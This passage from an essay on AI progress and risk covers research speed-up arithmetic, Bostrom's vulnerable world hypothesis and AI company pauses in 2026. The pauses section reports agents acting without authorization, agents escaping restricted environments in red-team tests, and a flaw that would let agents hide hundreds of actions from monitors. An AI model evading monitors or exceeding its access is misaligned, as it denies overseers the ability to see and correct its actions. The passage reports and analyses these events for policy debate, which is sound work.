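Even if that is accurate, it doesn't mean that research is going several times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

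1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If AI makes half the work on a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the pace would only double. The other half might be waiting for experiments to run, or deciding which ones are worth running. METR found that models were still poor at designing useful tests of AI systems, which takes this kind of judgment. But if AI made nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast, the project would go more than five times as fast. Progress could therefore look steady for years while AI takes over one task after another, then speed up sharply when AI reaches the last few.

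Most of the evidence about how far this has gone comes from the companies, such as OpenAI's figures on its agents' research tasks. A company that wants investors has a reason to make its research look fast, and even people with no such motive misjudge how AI affects their own work. In the 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down, but they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Outsiders would need to measure how quickly the models improve and separate AI's contribution from that of more computing power and staff.

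If research did speed up, both of Hoffman's requirements would become harder to meet. People would have less time to find the faults of one system before the next replaced it. AI could also speed up safety work, and OpenAI hopes it will, but the company writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

### Inventions that allow no second try

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued research will at some point produce a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world by then has far better policing and international government than it has today.

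Nuclear weapons are his example. To build one, a country needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are expensive and difficult to make. Physicists did not know this until they studied it. If people could have made a nuclear explosion in a kitchen from ordinary materials, any angry person could have destroyed a city, and nobody could have undone the discovery.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls such a discovery a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple and cheap instructions with which a small group of ordinary people could do catastrophic damage to humanity. None is known today. Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, expects that people will eventually find one and that AI far more capable than people would find it sooner. He mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that in the 1980s and 1990s looked for weapons to kill nearly everyone. If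 a group like that had a very capable AI system, the system would be dangerous even if it always obeyed them.

Hoffman's method can't deal with a recipe for ruin, because the first error would be the disaster. Giving billions of people hands-on access would make things worse, since a few of them would want to use the recipe. Slowing research would not be enough either if people eventually found the recipe and had no defense against it. Nielsen points out that the order of inventions matters. A germ that would kill millions in one population may do nothing in another that is already immune, so developing a vaccine first can turn a catastrophe into a minor event.

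But the claim that such recipes exist is little more than an educated guess. Nielsen says that he does not argue for it in detail, and that people's opinions of it depend a good deal on their training. He suspects that physicists and chemists find it plausible because they know how much energy and power is hidden in ordinary matter, while economists do not. Better arguments are hard to get, he says, because anyone who found a convincing recipe would be foolish to publish it, and any danger that people can already describe in detail did not take a superhuman intelligence to find. This is fair, but it leaves a skeptic with nothing to check. Five centuries of printing and machinery without a black ball are some evidence against the hypothesis, though Laplace's rule gives this evidence only modest weight.

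The main objection to acting on the hypothesis is that prevention might require dangerous powers. Suppose anyone could follow the recipe and one person in a million wanted to. In a world of eight billion, that would be 8,000 people. A police force that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight, and to stop those too it would have to know what nearly everyone was doing in private. Bostrom considers a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and he recognizes that a tyrant could use it to stay in power. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe.

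Governments may have a less drastic option than watching everyone if a dangerous technology requires a rare ingredient. They limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by monitoring uranium and plutonium. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies make, so inspectors could concentrate on data centers. Inspecting data centers would not work for a system that people can download and run themselves, because the developer can't recall the copies.

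### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused or delayed some of their work several times in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first case. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused one kind of training on the models it meant to release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also added automatic monitors that are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity. These use about a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitor.

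In September another OpenAI research model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and the company paused training again. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, training resumed on October 1, after an 11-day pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

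No incident prompted Anthropic to delay its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 30, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, says that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each of its most capable new models before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days and lets the authorities block a model's training or release. He considers a complete halt hard to achieve and undesirable.

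Other companies also asked for limits that day. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Under their plan, a company would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

One can read these events as an example of mistakes being corrected in time. The agents' behavior came to light while the damage was still small, and the company stopped, made repairs and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The September pause took 11 days, while Congress took 42 years after Hoover's conference to regulate car design. On this reading, the companies are doing roughly what Hoffman recommends.

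Critics think the pauses depend too much on the companies' goodwill. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic still released its new products in September and November. In October, before it sold shares to the public, it had also told investors about a delay of more than a month. The blogger accepts that this disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus is a legal risk.

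Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the offered wait of 14 days per model generation is too short. He supposes that six more generations might be enough for self-improvement to run its course. The waits would then total 84 days, which is not long to study systems that may be more capable than the people studying them. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down does not help much and the driver has to stop. The comparison assumes that there is a cliff ahead and that the driver can't see it in time, which is what he and Amodei disagree about.

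The two readings agree more than they seem to. The faults found so far did appear early, and the companies did respond. But their response was voluntary, and Amodei himself says only a law can make everyone comply. The employees who signed the July statement wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Car makers were under similar pressure after 1956, when Ford's safety features failed to sell, and they built much safer cars only once the law applied to all of them.

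A law would also have drawbacks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies could afford to comply with the rules and small ones could not. That is a reason to apply the rules only to the most capable systems, as Amodei proposes, though some safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no such law. Anthropic has promised to delay training again if its safeguards are not ready in January. Pauses of two or six weeks have not yet shown whether it would keep waiting while a competitor pulled ahead.
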